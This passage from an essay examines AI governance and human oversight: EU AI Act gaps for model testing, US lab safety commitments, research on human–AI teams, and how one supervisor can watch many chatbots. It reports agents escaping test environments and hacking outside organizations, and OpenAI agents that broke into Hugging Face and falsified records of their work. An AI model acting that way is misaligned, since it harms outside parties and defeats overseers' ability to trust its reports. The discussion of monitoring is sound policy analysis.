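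The Act also helps with the clinic's problem. Model providers must document certain information and supply it to the authorities or to companies that build on their models, and those companies have a dedicated channel for complaints. A start-up in Europe can therefore rely on the law for some of what it would have to negotiate under the brief's proposal. The brief also called for deepfakes to carry labels that people can see and marks that machines can detect, and the EU now requires both.

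Even so, the Act may not cover the testing of models. One article, reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office's questions included whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, the lawyer Barry Scannell said the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.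 An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of the text is more natural, since it is hard to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent got out by accident. But the official has a good point about the law's purpose, because people outside the laboratory suffer the same harm either way. The dispute is still open. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations might begin that month or in January. Even on the official's account, though, the Commission would have to wait until something had escaped. The brief contrasted its approach with the EU's decision to write new law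 for AI, but both approaches have trouble with an unreleased model.

American rules have also moved toward regulating developers. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable ones. It also said that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of such models on unspecified criteria. This falls far short of the hope expressed in the brief that companies would know in advance which rules applied to them.

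At the federal level, six companies have made commitments that apply however a model is used. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

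An internal team could catch problems in a model long before its release. Neither the brief nor the Commission's reading of the AI Act would ensure such early detection. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines covers the public auditing standards that Huttenlocher and colleagues considered necessary. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the two had agreed on what the audit was meant to find.

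## What must stay with people

Huttenlocher thinks AI should not take over some things at all, mainly responsibility. In July 2023 he told Goldsmith on the Data-Smart City Pod that city employees' responsibility to the public "belongs with humans", and he expected it to stay there "well past my lifetime".

### Responsibility to the public

Huttenlocher's remarks combine three claims: that AI cannot yet carry responsibility, that it should not, and that it never could. He made the first when he said that nobody is close to being able to delegate responsibility to AI. The phrase "belongs with humans" sounds more like the second. In 2023 he stopped short of the third, putting the date well past his lifetime rather than saying "never". He came closer to it in 2026, when he called the difference between human and machine reasoning permanent.

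Better models could overturn the claim about what AI can do now, but not the claim that AI should not be responsible, which depends on what a government owes its residents. A family whose benefits stop by mistake needs somebody who has to explain the decision and can reverse it, even if a chatbot makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. The claim that AI never could be responsible is the hardest to defend. Cities aren't people, yet residents can sue them, and a legislature might one day create a comparable legal status for software. Huttenlocher's advice to cities doesn't assume that this is impossible.

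Keeping responsibility with people is less demanding than it sounds. A commissioner is responsible for thousands of letters she has never read. Similarly, a city could leave every decision to machines and still name an official to take the blame. That would satisfy the wording of Huttenlocher's principle but do little for the family. Much therefore depends on whether the official can see what the machines are doing and change it.

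### A public office that uses AI

Huttenlocher wanted staff to use AI first as something to think with, the way they might try out a question on colleagues in the hallway. He was warier of letting a chatbot answer the public unsupervised, because a wrong or misleading answer from a government is "almost worse" than no answer. He suggested that supervisors, who already oversee clerks in public offices, could also oversee a group of chatbots. A chatbot could also check staff answers against the office's written policy and flag any that look inconsistent. He said these were "still design problems" and that no city could buy such a system off the shelf.

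Huttenlocher thought the office that does the work should own the deployment jointly with a central AI team that supplies expertise. Private companies would provide most of the technology. Sharing ownership is sensible because a central team that knows a lot about language models may know very little about building permits, and the permit office will hear the complaints.

Goldsmith offered a harder case from his time as deputy mayor of New York, when he visited the child welfare department and saw stacks of files on the supervisors' desks. The supervisors were supposed to use the files to tell which employees were outstanding and which needed correction, but nobody could have read them all. Huttenlocher agreed that a model like ChatGPT could help by summarizing the files and highlighting anything that looked like an exception. He said the summaries would not be completely accurate, "but neither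 are humans".

Suppose a supervisor has 300 files and time to read 20. Today she picks them by habit, or because somebody complained. A model could read all 300 and list 20 that look unusual, such as a family with four missed visits or a case that a worker closed two days after a doctor's report. She would then read those in full and talk to the caseworkers. She would probably spend her time better than before, and she would still make the decisions about employees and children.

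But the other 280 files are a problem. If a caseworker never visits a home but writes tidy notes, both the file and its summary look normal. An experienced supervisor might doubt the notes because she knows that nobody in that building answers the door on the first try. Huttenlocher says that algorithms lack this sort of judgment, yet deciding which files deserve a person's attention takes some of it. As a simple precaution, she could read a few unflagged files at random every week to find out what the model misses.

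### Fallible people and fragile algorithms

Huttenlocher bases his hopes for such offices on a distinction he credits to a colleague, that people are fallible while algorithms are fragile. People make mistakes, and much of what a bureaucracy does is allow for them. Without human judgment, algorithms can fail where a person would notice that something was wrong. He inferred that people and algorithms could make up for each other's weaknesses and that combining them would give "much, much better outcomes". In 2026 he added a general reason, that two people who think exactly alike are likely to reach a worse answer than two who don't.

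A person and a machine that make different errors can do better together than either does alone, but only if someone settles their disagreements well. Suppose each gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they disagree on the other 32%. If the person could always tell which of them was right, the pair would score 96%. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, the pair would score 80%, the same as either alone.

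One method that works is to pool independent answers by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. As Huttenlocher's reasoning predicts, groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors.

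In the offices he described, though, a person sees the machine's output and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, nearly all of which worked this way. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The 370 results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where participants chose among fixed options. For tasks such as writing or drawing, the average was a small gain that could have been due to chance.

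When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one task, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people managed 55%. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept all of them. In a bird identification task, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

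Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first. Again, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Few experimenters had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But in two reviews of largely separate evidence, a person and an AI together did not usually beat the better one alone.

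Huttenlocher's inference could still hold despite this if the problem is how people and AI work together. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this is only a correlation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) blame the experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical participant had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. Where people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.3), though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Where people got explanations without feedback,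 the combination did clearly worse (g = −0.31).

That is encouraging for a permit office, where staff soon find out whether an application was complete. But in child welfare, feedback is slow and one-sided. A supervisor may learn months later that a child left at home was harmed, but she will rarely learn that a child taken into care would have been safe with the parents.

People can also trust a machine too much. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that they may accept a machine's wrong recommendation because it seems authoritative, and that they may become less vigilant after a long run of accurate outputs. If so, people could end up supervising a more accurate system less carefully. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because they don't understand it or dislike automation. Huttenlocher told Goldsmith that offices would need procedures for combining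 AI with human judgment, and this evidence suggests that the gains depend largely on those procedures.

### Engineers and their tools

By 2026 Huttenlocher was applying the same ideas to software. At EmTech AI he called human reason and intelligence "more important today in the age of AI than it's ever been", according to the MIT transcript. He recommended pairing one or a few of a company's best engineers with perhaps "an army" of coding tools. He said a beginner who lets the tools run freely may get an interesting prototype, but not a reliable product.

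Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks but do worse where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

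Together with the research on combinations, this favors letting the tools write most of the code while people decide what to build, which is close to what Huttenlocher advised. It gives less support to the idea that human reason matters more than ever. Each engineer who directs the tools now affects far more code, so their decisions matter more. But if six people can do the work of fifty, as he said, the project needs much less human reasoning in total.

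Another question is where the next excellent engineers will come from. Huttenlocher said that great software architects, some without college degrees, get there through experience and the right mindset. Much of that experience used to come from junior jobs writing code, the work he thinks AI tools are most able to take over. He didn't directly address how engineers would gain that experience instead, but he did worry about AI's effect on learning. He compared teachers who ban AI to those who once banned programmable calculators, but also said students may have to hold off on using it until teachers can guide them, because AI can "wreak havoc with your ability to learn".

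Huttenlocher also complained that AI researchers have concentrated on what machines can do alone since the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can pass for a person. He wanted benchmarks that measure how much better a person and an AI do together than either does alone, and he admitted that these are harder to build. METR (2026) had this difficulty in February, in a trial of developers working with and without AI. Developers who expected AI to help them a great deal had become less likely to take part, so the trial was probably missing the most active AI users.

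*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in November. METR randomly assigned participants a newer or an older Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight. The pilot comes close to the benchmark Huttenlocher asked for, but it compares people using one model with people using another, so the 1.8-fold speed-up does not measure how much the person added.

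### Legibility and checking

Huttenlocher said that what an AI does has to be legible for people and AI to work together. He meant that a person can get some understanding of what the system was doing, which he distinguished from the system explaining or justifying itself. His example was a subtle bug. An engineer usually finds one by imagining what the programmer was thinking, but AI-generated code has no such thinking behind it. Senior engineers had told him it was better to throw the code out and have a person rewrite it.

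Berger and colleagues' findings suggest Huttenlocher was right to separate the two. An explanation can make bad advice more convincing, and people need a way to learn when to believe it.

Mathematics now has an extreme example of correct work that people don't understand. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some with certificates in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's spouse, had spent many years trying to prove one of the results and said the AI's proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

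In November people did more to make a result readable. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified and simplified the work and made it clearer.

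Checking the proof took expertise, but Huttenlocher usually uses "judgment" to mean decisions that people make knowing what will happen to themselves and others. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who is affected, and Lean can check one without any experience of life. Simplifying and clarifying are closer to judgment, because they require a sense of what another person will find hard. As he could point out, people also used judgment earlier, when they decided that the problem was worth solving, but that was decades ago, and the AI needed little more from them.

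In other work people still contribute more. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) improves on a slightly weaker result that the mathematicians had already proved when they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra whether they could strengthen it. The model suggested that they could and offered an approach, and they then developed a proof with a substantially different structure. They wrote that they were responsible for the final results. Huttenlocher's claim about responsibility fits both papers, since people put their names to them, but his claim about the growing importance of human reason fits the spanning tree paper badly.

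The difference between checking and judgment is easier to see in a child welfare office. Software may soon be better than a tired supervisor at checking that a summary matches the file. But whether a caseworker was right to leave a child at home is a matter of judgment, in Huttenlocher's sense, that no certificate can settle.

### One supervisor and many agents

Huttenlocher did not say how many chatbots one supervisor could oversee. Suppose a city's chatbots give 10,000 answers a day and a supervisor needs two minutes to check each one, so she can check 240 in eight hours. If a fault spoils one answer in a hundred and she checks a random sample, she has about a 91% chance of finding at least one bad answer on the first day. If the fault spoils only one in ten thousand, the chance is about 2%. Both figures assume that she recognizes every bad answer she checks.

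Sampling of this kind is good enough for parking permits. It may work better with chatbots than with clerks, because copies of the same chatbot tend to make the same mistake, which makes a pattern easier to spot. It is not good enough where a single rare mistake can kill someone. Clerks who don't know how to handle a case can also ask a supervisor, whereas a fragile algorithm may not detect that a case is unusual.

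The office could use more AI to check the chatbots, extending Huttenlocher's idea of chatbots that check staff. That would help if the checkers failed in different ways from the systems they checked. But the supervisor would see mostly what the checkers passed on to her, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified some records of their own work. A supervisor who reviews a sample at the end of the day also cannot undo every action the agents have taken. The office could require her approval before any step that is hard to reverse, but that would limit how many agents she can run.

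She would also need to stay alert. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays, and a city could slip answers with known mistakes into her sample. She would get the feedback that most of the experiments lacked, and her managers would find out when she had too much to watch. Under Huttenlocher's plan, the office that does the work would decide how much one supervisor can watch. It knows the cases best, but it also has a budget to meet, and giving each supervisor more chatbots will always be an easy way to save money.
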